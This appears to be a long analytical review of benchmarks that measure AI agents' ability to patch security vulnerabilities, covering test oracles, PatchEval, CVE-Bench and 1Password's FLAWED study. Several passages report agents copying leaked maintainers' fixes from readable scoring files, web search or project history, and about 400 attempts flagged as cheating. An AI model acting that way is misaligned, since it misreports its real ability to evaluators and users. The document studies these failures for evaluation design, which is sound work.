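One of the bugs was in `range()`, a PHP function that returns a list of values between two endpoints. The endpoints can be numbers or letters, and PHP also accepts mixtures such as `range(9.9, '0')`, where the second endpoint is a string containing a digit. PHP should treat both of these endpoints as numbers and return a list that counts down from 9.9 to 0.9.

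Instead, PHP crashed. It gives each type of value a number, and it checked whether both ends were text by adding their type numbers. If text is type 6, two pieces of text add up to 12, but so do a type 5 and a type 7. PHP therefore treated some pairs of other types as text, and trying to read them that way caused the crash.

Le and colleagues compare two patches. PHP's maintainers replaced the sum with a direct check of the types, so the call now returns its list. A more defensive patch checks the types just before the dangerous line and raises an error if either end of the range isn't text. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's existing tests. The developer's test compares the output of `range(9.9, '0')` with the exact list, so only the maintainers' patch passes.

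According to PHP's changelog, that same call caused the original crash. Le and colleagues give the crashing call as `range(9.9, [])`, but this is probably a mistake, because Moodle's *PHP 8.3* notes that PHP 8.3 rejects arrays there with an error. If the changelog is right, the PoC and the developer's test run the same line of PHP. The PoC only shows whether the program crashes, while the developer's test also checks the result.

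### Instructions for building and testing

The first two experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.0 in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. Le and colleagues ran the agent on all 112 bugs twice, once without telling it how to build and test the project and once with the exact scripts that the harness uses. The table gives pass rates in percent, first without the scripts and then with them.

| Language | PoC | Regression tests | Developer's test |
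|---|---|---|---|
| C/C++ (25 bugs) | 72.0 → 92.0 | 92.0 → 88.0 | 28.0 → 36.0 |
| Go (62 bugs) | 72.6 → 69.4 | 100 → 100 | 40.3 → 41.9 |
| Rust (25 bugs) | 80.0 → 84.0 | 96.0 → 100 | 56.0 → 56.0 |
| All | 74.1 → 77.7 | 97.3 → 97.3 | 41.1 → 43.8 |

The scripts mattered mainly in C and C++. Almost every Go or Rust project builds with its language's standard command, but each C or C++ project has its own build procedure, and an agent that can't work it out can't test its patch.

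The 20-point rise is from 18 to 23 of the 25 bugs, and the rise on the developer's test is from 7 to 9. Each condition ran only once. Even if the scripts helped with five bugs and hurt with none, five changes in the same direction would happen by chance one time in 16. Another run, in which the agent had both the scripts and a PoC, also stopped the crash in 23 cases, which makes the higher figure more believable. The effect is probably real, but it could easily be 10 points or 30.

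### Readable and unreadable PoCs

In the second experiment, the agent also received the PoC. The harness uses the PoC to score every run, so the agent saw part of the test in advance.

| Bugs | PoC given to the agent | PoC | Regression tests | Developer's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go (62) | None | 69.4 | 100 | 41.9 |
| Go (62) | A short Go program | 95.2 | 98.4 | 48.4 |
| C/C++ (25) | None | 92.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 |
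| C/C++ (25) | Mostly input files | 92.0 | 92.0 | 36.0 |

A Go PoC is a small program that calls the vulnerable function, so an agent that reads it can learn which function is at fault, which arguments trigger the bug and sometimes what the correct behavior is. When Sonnet 4.0 had the PoC, its patches stopped the PoC for 59 Go bugs, up from 43, but passed the developer's test for only 30, up from 26. Most of the gain therefore came from patches that stopped the PoC but failed the developer's test. Le and colleagues wrote 37 of the 62 Go PoCs, because the original reports didn't include one.

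In C and C++, the PoC made no difference to either score. Le and colleagues conclude that the form of a PoC matters much more than whether the agent has one, because a binary file shows only that some input crashes the program. That is plausible, but this comparison is weak evidence for it. Sonnet 4.0 already stopped 23 of the 25 crashes without the PoC, so the PoC could have helped with at most two more. The agent also had the crash report, which points to the line that failed. The researchers label these PoCs as binary, but their inventory lists only 10 of the 25 that way, with 10 text files and 5 source programs. A better experiment would give agents the same bugs with the PoC in both forms.

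### Three generations of Claude

The third experiment kept the default settings and changed the model.

| Model | Stopped the PoC | Passed the developer's test | Stopped the PoC but failed the developer's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 87 (77.7%) | 49 (43.8%) | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95 (84.8%) | 54 (48.2%) | 41 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 101 (90.2%) | 68 (60.7%) | 33 |

Claude Opus 4.7 stopped the crash for 101 of the 112 bugs, but 33 of those 101 patches failed the developer's test. The other 67% passed, which is close to the result in PatchBench, where 61% of Codex's PoC-stopping patches solved their task. It is also within the range that Team Atlanta's reviewers found by reading patches. The bugs and models differ, so the agreement may be partly coincidence.

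The regression tests caught few of these patches. Opus 4.7's patches passed them for 106 of the 112 bugs, so the tests can account for at most 6 of the 33 failures. Existing tests do better in some benchmarks. In *Vul4Py* (Bui et al., 2026), a set of 100 Python vulnerabilities, functional tests rejected one in eight patches that had stopped the exploit.

Between Sonnet 4.0 and Opus 4.7, the number of developer's tests passed rose by 19 and the number of PoCs stopped rose by 14. These figures don't support Le and colleagues' claim that results on developer's tests improve "only marginally" with newer models. The claim makes more sense if progress is measured by the percentage drop in failures. PoC failures fell by 56%, from 25 to 11, while developer's-test failures fell by 30%, from 63 to 44. Opus 4.7 is no longer Anthropic's newest model. Opus 5.5, which Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues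 tested in the same month, might further narrow the gap between PoC and developer's-test results.

The three experiments suggest that the developer's test is probably better for comparing models rather than prompts. Giving Sonnet 4.0 a readable PoC raised its PoC score on the Go bugs by 26 points, twice the gain from replacing Sonnet 4.0 with Opus 4.7 on the whole set. On the developer's test, the newer model gained 17 points, while no change to the prompt gained more than 8.

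Many of these fixes were public before the companies trained the models. Le and colleagues argue that memorization can't explain the gap between the two scores, because a model that recalled the exact fix would pass the developer's test too. This is a good argument about the 33 failures, but some of the 68 successes may still be recalled fixes. Shen and colleagues raised the same doubt about SEC-bench.

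### Whether the rejected patches are bad

Le and colleagues report no manual review of the 33 patches, so it is unclear how many are wrong and how many are good repairs that differ from the maintainers'. Yu, Shi and colleagues (2026), from the same research group, acknowledge that developers' tests can encode a preferred repair strategy or even coding conventions.

One estimate comes from the evaluation of a repair tool in *CodeMechanic* (2026), which includes a manual review of all 51 of the tool's patches that stopped their PoC. They fell into three equal groups:

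- 17 behaved the same as the developers' repair, sometimes with harmless extra checks.
- 17 prevented the reported memory error but left other problems that the developers had also fixed.
- 17 broke something the program was meant to do.

So half of the patches that behaved differently from the developers' repair were still acceptable ways to stop the reported error. If half of Opus 4.7's 33 failures were also acceptable, about one in six of its 101 patches would be bad, instead of one in three. That estimate is probably too low, because a developer's test checks only a few inputs, and a patch that fails it has usually changed something the maintainers cared enough about to test. Whether a patch is acceptable also depends on what the user needs, since a repair that blocks one attack but leaves related problems in place may be fine for a week but not as a permanent fix.

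For the same reason, Le and colleagues go too far when they call a patch that stops the PoC from working but breaks part of a feature "strictly worse than no fix at all". They worry that such a patch hides the vulnerability and gives false assurance. But the defensive PHP patch blocks the dangerous access, though it also blocks some valid calls, and someone whose server was under attack might reasonably install it until a better one was available.

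Researchers have more experience with this oracle in SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark of general programming tasks that also scores patches with tests from the maintainers' change. OpenAI had experienced engineers review 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a version that human annotators had already screened, with at least six reviews per task. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the engineers found that some tests required a particular implementation and others required something the bug report never mentioned. OpenAI had picked tasks on which models gave inconsistent results, so flawed tests are probably less common in the other 362. The revised tests in *PatchEval-Verified*, a security benchmark, are meant to accept valid repairs that differ from the official patch.

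Developers' tests can also be too lenient. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a bug in Django, a framework for building websites, that required matching changes to two functions: one that makes text safe to display and one that turns web addresses into links. The developer's test runs only the first function, so a patch that omits the change to the second still passes.

*SWE-ABS* (2026) measured how often this happens by writing stricter tests for SWE-bench Verified. Those tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches that had passed the originals, or about 20%. Before this count, *SWE-ABS* had to revise its new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks because they depended on details of the reference patch. It seems hard to make tests stricter without tying them to one solution.

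Le and colleagues suggest treating the pass rate on developers' tests as a lower bound on the quality of patches. This works only if the tests wrongly reject more patches than they wrongly accept. Nobody has measured both rates for these 112 bugs, so the 60.7% for Opus 4.7 could be too low or too high.

The oracle also limits which bugs an evaluator can use. Le and colleagues excluded every bug whose fix came without a meaningful new test, and every project that takes more than half an hour to build and test. *Benchmarking Automated Security Patch Backporting* (2026), which tests tools that adapt an existing fix to another version of a program, shows roughly how much this kind of filter removes. Of 634 cases, 179 had a fix that changed a test file, and only 45 (7%) had a working build, a working PoC and a developer's test that ran. Well-maintained projects are overrepresented among the remaining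 bugs. Agents may do worse on neglected software, where they have fewer tests to check their work.

### Published fixes within the agent's reach

Le and colleagues also describe five incidents from runs with Claude Code and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In three of them, the agent found the answer.

In one run, the agent had access to web search. The bug was in a Go library for compressed files, and the agent fetched the published fix within its first four actions. Its patch passed both the PoC and the developer's test.

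In another run, on an early version of the harness, the agent could read the folder that held the scoring files, including the maintainers' patch. The agent's edits matched that patch exactly. Le and colleagues now keep those files where the agent can't read them.

The third incident is more ambiguous. It involved a library that removes dangerous code from web pages, and the report described the bug as a recurrence of an older one. The agent looked up the older bug in the project's history, found a change that matched the eventual fix, and followed it almost line for line. As Le and colleagues say, a human developer would have done the same. Their harness now deletes the whole history, including earlier changes that an agent could legitimately use in practice, although only the changes made after the buggy version would have been unavailable to a defender.

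*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) measures how much such later changes can add to a score. It uses SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, whose task files included these changes. When the researchers removed them, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 57.45% to 50.58%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell by 3.7 points and GPT-5.4's by 3.3, while other models' scores hardly changed.

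Opening the fix directly can't explain the whole drop for Opus 4.6, because the agent did that in just 4.67% of tasks. The rest may be due to luck or to help from other parts of the history. The prompt had a much larger effect. When prompted to inspect the history, two Qwen models scored 17 and 21 points higher with the leak than without it. An evaluator using one prompt could therefore see no sign of a problem that is very large with another.

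*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports that SWE-bench leaked fixes in the same way before SWE-Bench Pro did. Reading the agent's transcript is one way to catch this. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes a Django task in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 found a fix in the history, noticed that the code didn't contain it yet, and reproduced it. The model also reproduced the fix's explanatory comment, which is strong evidence of copying.

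### Faults that make a good agent fail

The other two incidents lowered the agent's score. Before Claude Code runs a command, it sends the command to a smaller model for a safety check. The harness had no connection to that model, so each check hung for about two minutes before Claude Code ran the command anyway. At that rate, 15 commands would use up the whole 30 minutes. The agent's transcript showed nothing unusual, and Le and colleagues found the cause only in the logs of requests to the models. The delays affected large projects most, because agents need more commands to explore and test them, so the scores alone would have made the model look bad at large projects.

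The last incident involved Fiber, a Go web framework. The agent repaired the bug correctly and then, as instructed, updated a test to cover the repair. The maintainers had changed the same test, so their edits conflicted with the agent's when the harness tried to insert their version. The harness recorded a failure without running the maintainers' test. Le and colleagues now restore the affected test files before inserting the maintainers' version.

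Such collisions occurred in up to about 32% of cases in one run. On 112 bugs, that is around 36 collisions, more than the 33-patch difference between Opus 4.7's two scores. Without this repair to the harness, the gap between stopping the PoC and passing the maintainers' tests could have looked about twice as large.

Developers also train models on benchmark runs, using the score to decide what the model should imitate. A model trained on the Fiber result would learn to avoid writing tests, and one trained on runs that used the leaked fixes would learn to look for an existing fix.

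### The survey and the checklist

Le and colleagues then looked for nine possible problems in 13 existing benchmarks and datasets. Five are used with AI agents, five were built for older repair tools, and three are collections of vulnerabilities with no software for running tests.

| Feature | What the survey found |
|---|---|
| Oracle | SEC-bench, ARVO and ExtractFix judge a patch by the PoC alone |
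| Form of the PoC | No benchmark controls it |
| Project history | Six keep the full history, including the fix |
| Languages | Each security benchmark that can run code covers only C/C++ or only Java |
| Access to files | No benchmark fully limits what the agent can read |
| Time limits | Only SWE-bench and PatchAgent state theirs, and none monitors hidden calls to other models |
| Safety of the tests | SWE-bench and MultiSWE-bench don't handle collisions; four others run tests the agent may have changed |
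| Build instructions | No benchmark measures their effect |
| Internet access | No benchmark blocks it at the level of the network |

None of the five agent benchmarks avoids all nine problems. PatchAgent does best, but it is a repair tool, and its developers, Yu, Guo and colleagues, include Xing, one of the three researchers who did the survey. The survey also omits several newer benchmarks, including PatchBench, which has safeguards against leaked fixes.

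The entry for SWE-bench may be too favourable. Le and colleagues say it thoroughly cleans the history of its Python projects, but the task in which Sonnet 4.6 copied a fix from the history was a Python task. That run may have used an older copy of the benchmark.

The survey mostly shows which problems are possible. An unblocked internet connection distorts a score only if an agent uses it to look up the fix, and Le and colleagues didn't rerun the 13 benchmarks to find out how often that happens. They instead tested each factor on their own dataset so that they could hold everything else constant.

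They ask evaluators to publish five things with every score:

1. The exact prompt, including any instructions specific to one bug.
2. The tools the agent could use and what it could reach on the network.
3. Where the source code came from, and what the evaluators removed from it.
4. Which checks a patch had to pass.
5. An analysis of the failures that separates bad patches from timeouts and faults in the harness.

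They also recommend reporting results with and without the PoC and the build instructions. Most of this takes little effort. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) covers the second and third items in two paragraphs. It bans web access and the commands that display project history. Where the researchers couldn't block those commands, they counted any successful run that used one as a failure. Deleting the later history would be safer, because an agent may find another way to read it.

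Analyzing the failures takes the most work, since somebody has to read the logs and often the patches too. For people buying a patching tool, Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* reduces the list to four questions: whether the score includes the maintainers' tests, whether the agent had access to the internet or the project's history, what instructions on building and testing were in its prompt, and how the vendor counted timeouts and errors in the harness.

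## PatchEval, CVE-Bench and vulnerabilities that do not crash the program

Most of the bugs discussed so far are memory errors, which a sanitizer can catch in any program because no program should read or write outside its own memory. Serious flaws in Python, JavaScript and Go tend to be of other kinds, such as running a command that an attacker has hidden in a file name (injection) or showing one customer another customer's invoices (broken access control). These flaws don't crash the program, because the code is running as written.

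One example is `whereis`, a small JavaScript package that reports where a program is installed. It put the word `which` before the name the user typed and passed the result to the shell, the program that carries out typed commands. If the name was `git; touch hacked`, the shell looked up git and then created a file called `hacked`. The maintainers' fix passes the name directly to the `which` program without a shell, so a semicolon is treated as part of the name.

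To test a patch for `whereis`, somebody has to write an exploit and decide what counts as success, for example by using that name and then checking for the file. A patch that only rejects semicolons would pass this test but still let an attacker join commands with `&&`. For access control, the test's author also has to know the application's rules, such as who may delete which project.

Evaluators usually validate a security test by checking that it fails on the vulnerable version and passes on the maintainers' fixed version, but this only shows that the test accepts one correct repair.

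### Rerunning the original exploit

*VulnRepairEval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests patches with published exploits. The researchers started with 448 CVEs in Python projects, found runnable exploit code for more than 100, and kept 23. A patch succeeds if the exploit works on an unpatched copy of the program and fails on the patched copy. There are no functionality tests, so deleting the vulnerable feature would also count as a success.

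The model received the vulnerable source files but no description of the flaw. Its instructions were to look for errors and vulnerabilities and write a patch, or to reply with a set phrase if no changes were necessary. The benchmark therefore tested detection as well as repair, though the model only had to search the vulnerable files.

The best of the 12 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, repaired 5 of the 23 vulnerabilities (22%), and the average was about 7%. Many models failed by reporting no vulnerability. DeepSeek V3 reported none or produced no patch in 20 cases, and OpenAI's three models did so in 10 to 13 cases each. Wang and colleagues suspect that training penalizes false alarms too heavily. A simpler explanation may be that the prompt did not identify the code as vulnerable and allowed the model to answer that it was not.

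DeepSeek V3 repaired all three vulnerabilities it attempted. All three were uses of an unsafe function for loading configuration files, which are among the easiest flaws to recognise and fix. Gemini 2.5 Pro always wrote a patch rather than declaring the code safe, but it missed the vulnerable code in 14 cases.

DeepSeek V3 scored higher than 22% when it worked step by step in SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent. It repaired 6 cases and reported that only 6 had no vulnerability. Its patches tended to filter out dangerous inputs instead of correcting the program's logic, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge may block the exploit without removing the root cause. DeepSeek R1 did worse in SWE-agent, falling from 4 repairs to 1.

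These scores are mainly of historical interest. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and many of their patches failed because the patch file was malformed, for example with missing line numbers. Agents that edit the code directly avoid that problem.

### PatchEval's tests and first results

PatchEval, released in November 2025, is much larger. Wei and colleagues collected 1,000 CVEs from 2015 to 2025 in Python, JavaScript and Go, covering 65 CWEs. Four security researchers reduced each official fix to the lines that remove the vulnerability. Eight senior experts then checked the reduced fixes and revised 103 of them.

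Only 230 of the CVEs have a working exploit test. The team found public tests or exploits for 442 and got 192 of them running, spending at most two hours on each. For the other 558, they tried to write an exploit under the same limit and succeeded with 38. Five out of six tests therefore come from public material, often the project's own tests. As with developers' tests, this probably favours well-maintained projects.

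In the easier setting, the model receives the vulnerable functions, a description of the vulnerability, and an older fix for the same type of weakness. In the end-to-end setting, an agent receives the description and the whole repository, and has to find the faulty code itself. A patch must pass the exploit test and the project's unit tests. The table shows how many of the 230 vulnerabilities each of three agents repaired using Gemini 2.5 Pro.

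| Agent | Given the functions | Given the repository | Given the repository and test feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 53 | 32 | 87 |
| OpenHands | 49 | 43 | 82 |
| Claude Code | 43 | 29 | – |

The best result without feedback was 53 vulnerabilities repaired (23%), or 43 (19%) when the agent had to find the vulnerable code. Gemini 2.5 Pro repaired 52 without an agent framework when given the vulnerable functions, so the frameworks added almost nothing in that setting.

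The gain from feedback is hard to interpret because the feedback came from the same tests used for scoring. An agent may have learned only to pass those tests, as seems to have happened when Le and colleagues gave an agent readable PoCs.

Most failed patches did not stop the exploit. Some did not run because of a mismatched quotation mark or an undefined variable. On average, the models and agents repaired 32.5% of vulnerabilities whose official fix changed one to five lines, 7.7% of those whose fix changed more than 20 lines, and none of the seven whose fix changed more than two files. Some failures had little to do with the model's ability. DeepSeek-R1 repaired 44 vulnerabilities on its own but 6 in Claude Code, where 218 of its 224 failures were timeouts. Claude Code is designed for Anthropic's models and probably worked badly with this one.

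Unit tests rejected 12 of the 53 DeepSeek-V3 patches that had stopped the exploit. A patch described by Wei and colleagues shows why these tests also matter for security. A toolkit for Prometheus, a server-monitoring program, stores the results of recent login checks. It stored each result under a key made by joining the user name, the stored form of the password, and the password the user typed, with nothing to separate them. An attacker could therefore craft a user name and password that produced the same key as a different login.

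A model patched this by leaving the typed password out of the key, which stopped the exploit. But one of the project's tests logs in as "alice" with the right password, then tries a wrong one, and passes only if the second login is refused. The patched program failed this test, apparently because it reused the result of the first login. If so, any password would have worked once alice had logged in, which is arguably worse than the original flaw.

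Wei and colleagues suggest that a language model could replace the tests when an approximate answer is enough, because the two models they used as judges agreed with the tests on 76% to 81% of patches. But roughly 80% of the patches failed the tests, so a judge that rejected every patch would have agreed about as often.

### Newer scores on PatchEval

In July 2026, the PatchEval team published *PatchEval-Verified*, with revised tests for the same 230 vulnerabilities. Codex repaired 193 (84%) with GPT-5.6 Sol and 187 (81%) with GPT-5.5. The lowest of the nine listed results was 144 (63%), for Qwen 3.7 Plus in OpenCode. These agents had to find the faulty code themselves, so the comparable earlier score is 19%.

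Part of this improvement probably comes from the revised tests, because some of the old ones accepted only one way of fixing the bug. *ContraFix* (2026) presents a tool that repaired 166 of 225 PatchEval vulnerabilities two months before the revision. The tool's developers read the 59 failed patches and judged that 26 had the same logic as the official fix and had failed for reasons unrelated to the repair. They had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but even if they were right, the old tests lowered the tool's score by only about 12 percentage points, whereas the best score rose by 65. Better models and agents probably account for most of the rise.

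The new scores may still be somewhat too high. *ExploreRepair* (2026) found that only 176 of the 230 cases have both an exploit test and unit tests. In the other 54, a patch that disables the vulnerable feature might pass. The packaged project copies that agents work in also contain the original fix, in a file called `fix.patch`. The setup instructions say agents should not use reference fixes but do not mention hiding this file. Le and colleagues once caught an agent copying a fix that was accessible in this way. There is no evidence that this happened in PatchEval-Verified, and copying would not always work, because some original fixes may fail the stronger tests.

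The agent framework also seems to make some difference. Averaged over three models, the specialised agent in *EviRepair* (2026) repaired 79.1% of PatchEval's vulnerabilities, compared with 71.9% for OpenCode and 70.0% for Codex. But on PatchBench, general agents did better than the specialised systems. *EviRepair*'s agent first works out from the vulnerability report how an attack would proceed, which may be more useful when there is no crash to start from. The agent's developers ran the comparison themselves, and other groups haven't yet repeated it.

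There is some evidence that an exploit test combined with functional tests is a good oracle for such flaws. On Vul4Py's 100 Python vulnerabilities, two agents produced 54 patches that passed both kinds of test. Bui et al. compared these patches with the human fixes and rejected only 3, a much smaller share than Team Atlanta's reviewers rejected. However, neither agent repaired more than 30 vulnerabilities, and those were presumably the easier ones.

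### Twenty CVEs and three prompts

*I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated* (Gatti Pinheiro, 2026) presents a small benchmark built mainly to study how models fail. It is called CVE-Bench, a name that at least two other benchmarks share. One, which Wei and colleagues list among earlier work, tests repair on 509 vulnerabilities in Java, JavaScript, Python and PHP. Another, *cve bench*, sets up vulnerable web applications for agents to exploit, so its scores do not measure patching ability.

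Gatti Pinheiro's version has 20 vulnerabilities from 18 Python projects, published in late 2025 and early 2026. He left out fixes that needed extensive restructuring, so most of the official fixes are compact. Each agent worked on every vulnerability three times, with a different prompt each time:

- **Advisory:** the published security report, which usually explains the flaw and sometimes names the file and function.
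- **Diagnose:** what an attacker can do, with no indication of where the flaw is.
- **Locate:** the exact file and function, with only a hint of what is wrong.

The agent could search, read and edit files and run the project's tests, but Gatti Pinheiro gave it no shell because he worried that it would use one to look up the fix. It had at most 20 turns. The patch then had to pass a hidden security test and the existing regression tests. The five models came from OpenAI and Poolside, which makes the Laguna models. Anthropic's models were too expensive for him to include.

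| Model | Advisory (of 20) | Diagnose (of 20) | Locate (of 20) | Total (of 60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 12 | 8 | 10 | 30 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 10 | 11 | 8 | 29 (48%) |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 10 | 10 | 6 | 26 (43%) |
| Laguna XS.2 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 20 (33%) |
| Laguna M.1 | 9 | 4 | 6 | 19 (32%) |

Across all five models, 49 of 100 runs succeeded with the advisory, compared with 39 with the diagnose prompt and 36 with the locate prompt. Models apparently did no better when told the exact function but not the flaw than when told the flaw but not the function.

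### How the patches failed

Gatti Pinheiro read the records of the runs and found four recurring failures. He calls the first "wrong-search drift". In one task, a login component accepted unverified email addresses, and the fix was a two-line check. GPT-5.5 opened the right file on its third turn, concluded that the problem was elsewhere, and spent its remaining turns reading other files without editing anything.

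The second failure was running out of turns halfway through a fix. GPT-5.5 correctly identified that python-multipart, which reads data from web forms, needed limits on the number and size of headers. On its last turn, it added settings for the limits but no code to enforce them.

The third was a partial fix, in which the agent closed some routes to the vulnerability and stopped once the visible tests passed. In the fourth, the agent edited the wrong part of the right file. For example, JupyterHub, a server for shared programming notebooks, checked for forged requests from other websites but allowed too many exceptions. GPT-5.4 mini removed one exception but left the dangerous one. The patch passed every regression test, so a developer would have had no warning that the vulnerability remained.

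The 20-turn limit contributed heavily to the first two failures. GPT-5.5 and Laguna M.1 each ended between 16 and 20 of their 60 runs without editing anything. When GPT-5.5 made an edit, it succeeded about 70% of the time. It repaired 81% of the vulnerabilities in *PatchEval-Verified*, where it had a full coding agent and a description of the flaw, compared with 60% on CVE-Bench with the advisory. CVE-Bench's vulnerabilities are newer, so the models are less likely to have memorized the fixes, which may explain part of the gap. The restricted tools and the turn limit probably also contributed.

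### The tests that rejected valid fixes

Gatti Pinheiro had planned to use the maintainers' own tests, but many fixes came without any. He therefore had Claude Sonnet write a security test for each vulnerability, using the advisory, the vulnerable code and the official fix. He checked that every test failed before the fix and passed after it.

On 28 May 2026, he reported that five of the 20 tests had rejected valid fixes that differed from the official one. His original check could not have caught this because it tried each test on only one correct fix. Correcting the tests raised each model's solve rate by 3 to 7 percentage points, or two to four runs out of 60. The ranking stayed the same, but some differences between the OpenAI and Laguna models became statistically significant for the first time. A revision on 1 June changed only the wording.

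A quarter of the tests were faulty, and fixing them changed one of the study's main conclusions. Four of the 20 vulnerabilities went unsolved by every model in every run. Gatti Pinheiro says the tests for these four are sound and the models' edits were insufficient.

### Costs

GPT-5.5 repaired 30 cases and GPT-5.4 mini repaired 26, but GPT-5.5 cost about 12 times as much per run and about ten times as much per successful repair. Gatti Pinheiro concludes that the cheaper OpenAI models are the rational choice because their results are statistically indistinguishable from GPT-5.5's, but the sample is too small to rule out a real difference. The turn limit also hurt GPT-5.5 more because it reads more before it edits. GPT-5.4 nano broke existing behaviour in 8 runs, compared with 2 for GPT-5.5.

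The costs were small in any case. He spent just under $100 on the whole project, so GPT-5.5's 60 runs must have cost less than $1.70 each. A company pays more than that for the ten minutes a developer spends discovering that a patch is wrong.

### How little 20 CVEs can settle

The usual approximate 95% confidence interval for a success rate p measured on n independent cases is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

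For GPT-5.5's 12 successes out of 20 with the advisory, this gives 60% ± 21 points. The model's true success rate on vulnerabilities of this kind could be anywhere from roughly 39% to 81%.

The overall rate of 50% comes from 60 runs, three on each of 20 CVEs. Independent runs would give a narrower interval of 37% to 63%, but these runs are probably correlated, because a vulnerability that is easy with one prompt is likely to be easy with the others. The second and third runs on a CVE therefore add less information than runs on new CVEs would. If ρ is the correlation between the results of two runs on the same CVE, the 60 runs are equivalent to about 60 / (1 + 2ρ) independent runs.

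| Correlation ρ | Equivalent independent runs | 95% interval for a 50% score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 37% to 63% |
| 0.5 | 30 | 32% to 68% |
| 1 | 20 | 28% to 72% |

The same problem weakens the comparison between companies. Gatti Pinheiro reports that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 nano each beat both Laguna models by a significant margin, with p-values from 0.015 to 0.040. His test uses only the runs that one model solved and the other didn't, and treats all 60 runs as independent. The p-values also appear to be one-sided, meaning they cover only chance differences in the OpenAI models' favour. His counts give two-sided values, the usual choice, of 0.029, 0.034, 0.055 and 0.081, so two of the four comparisons miss the conventional threshold of 0.05 even before allowing for repeated CVEs. The four comparisons also leave out GPT-5.4 mini, whose lead over the Laguna models was smaller. The OpenAI models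 may well be better, but the evidence is weaker than the original p-values suggest.

Gatti Pinheiro estimates that detecting a meaningful difference between models from the same company would take about 700 tasks. If runs on the same CVE had a correlation of 0.5, repeating the same 20 CVEs any number of times would give no more information than 40 independent runs. A similar limit applies to the 1Password study, whose 6,080 patches cover only six vulnerabilities.

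## The 1Password study of 6,080 patches for six new vulnerabilities

In August 2026, Off-by-1 Labs, a new research team at the password-manager company 1Password, published *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*. For the study, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 write 6,480 patches for six vulnerabilities. Of the 6,080 patches they counted, 26.0% removed the vulnerability and left the program's behaviour intact. The trade press repeated that figure widely. Critics then pointed out that language models had graded the patches, and that the paper itself described serious grading errors.

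### Six vulnerabilities chosen to be difficult

Mierczuk and colleagues chose serious flaws in widely used open-source software. The severity scores below run up to 10.

| Software | What an attacker could do | Disclosed in 2026 | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring AI, a Java toolkit for AI applications | Run code without logging in | 26 March | 9.8 |
| Apache ActiveMQ, which passes messages between programs | Run code after logging in | 7 April | 8.8 |
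| Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent | Run code by planting instructions in text the agent reads | 23 April | 10.0 |
| Linux kernel ("Copy Fail") | Gain full control from an ordinary user account | 29 April | 7.8 |
| Google Chrome | Escape the sandbox that isolates web pages | 12 May | 8.3 |
| Exim, a mail server | Run code without logging in | 12 May | 9.8 |

The maintainers had already fixed all six vulnerabilities, so the researchers could compare the patches with those fixes. The vulnerabilities were so recent that the models were unlikely to have seen the fixes in training.

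The most important criterion was complexity. Each official fix had to substantially change several files, functions or code paths. Fixes in CyberGym-E2E are typically much smaller, and success rates in PatchEval were lower for longer fixes. The 26% is therefore an estimate for hard repairs, and most vulnerabilities are probably easier to fix.

### How FLAWED works

The researchers built a program called FLAWED ("Fix-Like Artifacts With Embedded Defects") to run the trial. It works in four steps:

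1. A researcher writes a bug specification, which describes the vulnerability and the maintainers' fix. It can include a script that the agent may run to see whether the vulnerability is still there.
2. FLAWED starts many agents, each in its own isolated container and without access to the maintainers' fix.
3. The model that wrote a patch grades it in a fresh session, and the other model grades it as well.
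4. A separate check reads the agent's transcript to see whether it tried to look up the maintainers' fix.

The agents worked in three modes. In one, the agent wrote a single patch. In another, a validator checked the patch and the agent could revise it. In the third, the agent explored freely. Each vulnerability also had nine prompts, which differed in writing style, in instructions, and in how complete and correct their information was. Each model made 20 attempts at every combination:

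2 models × 6 vulnerabilities × 3 modes × 9 prompts × 20 attempts = 6,480

The last step flagged 400 attempts (6%) as cheating, and the researchers excluded them because copying a fix doesn't show an ability to write one. Excluding them can't have changed the result much. The overall rate was 26.0% without them, and would have been 30.6% if all 400 patches had been clean fixes or 24.4% if none had been.

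The two models differed systematically in how they graded their own work, so the published figures give both graders equal weight.

### The five outcomes

1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), the October revision of the company's announcement, sorts the patches into five groups.

| Outcome | Share of 6,080 patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the vulnerability and kept the program's behaviour | 26.0% |
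| Fixed it but wrongly changed other behaviour | 20.1% |
| Did not fix it | 49.4% |
| Fixed it but added a new vulnerability | 2.3% |
| Did not fix it and added a new vulnerability | 2.2% |

The 49.4% is what remains after subtracting the other four percentages. TechRadar's *Shock horror* gives 49.3%, presumably because of rounding. "Did not fix it" includes patches that closed some routes to the vulnerability but left at least one open.

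The success rate depends heavily on whether the second group counts as successful. These patches might reject valid inputs along with malicious ones, or replace a list of permitted values with a list of forbidden ones. Including them raises the rate to 46.1%. CyberScoop reported a 47% success rate at patching "without introducing new problems", but that description fits only the 26%.

1Password also classed more than a third of the patches in the first two groups as fragile, meaning that they block the path to a dangerous operation but leave the operation in place. Spring AI, for example, passed users' text to an evaluator that could execute code hidden in it. The models often escaped certain characters so that they would be read as plain text. The right repair was to switch to a restricted evaluator that can't run such code. Like a patch for `whereis` that only rejects semicolons, escaping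 works until an attacker finds an input that the patch's author didn't think of.

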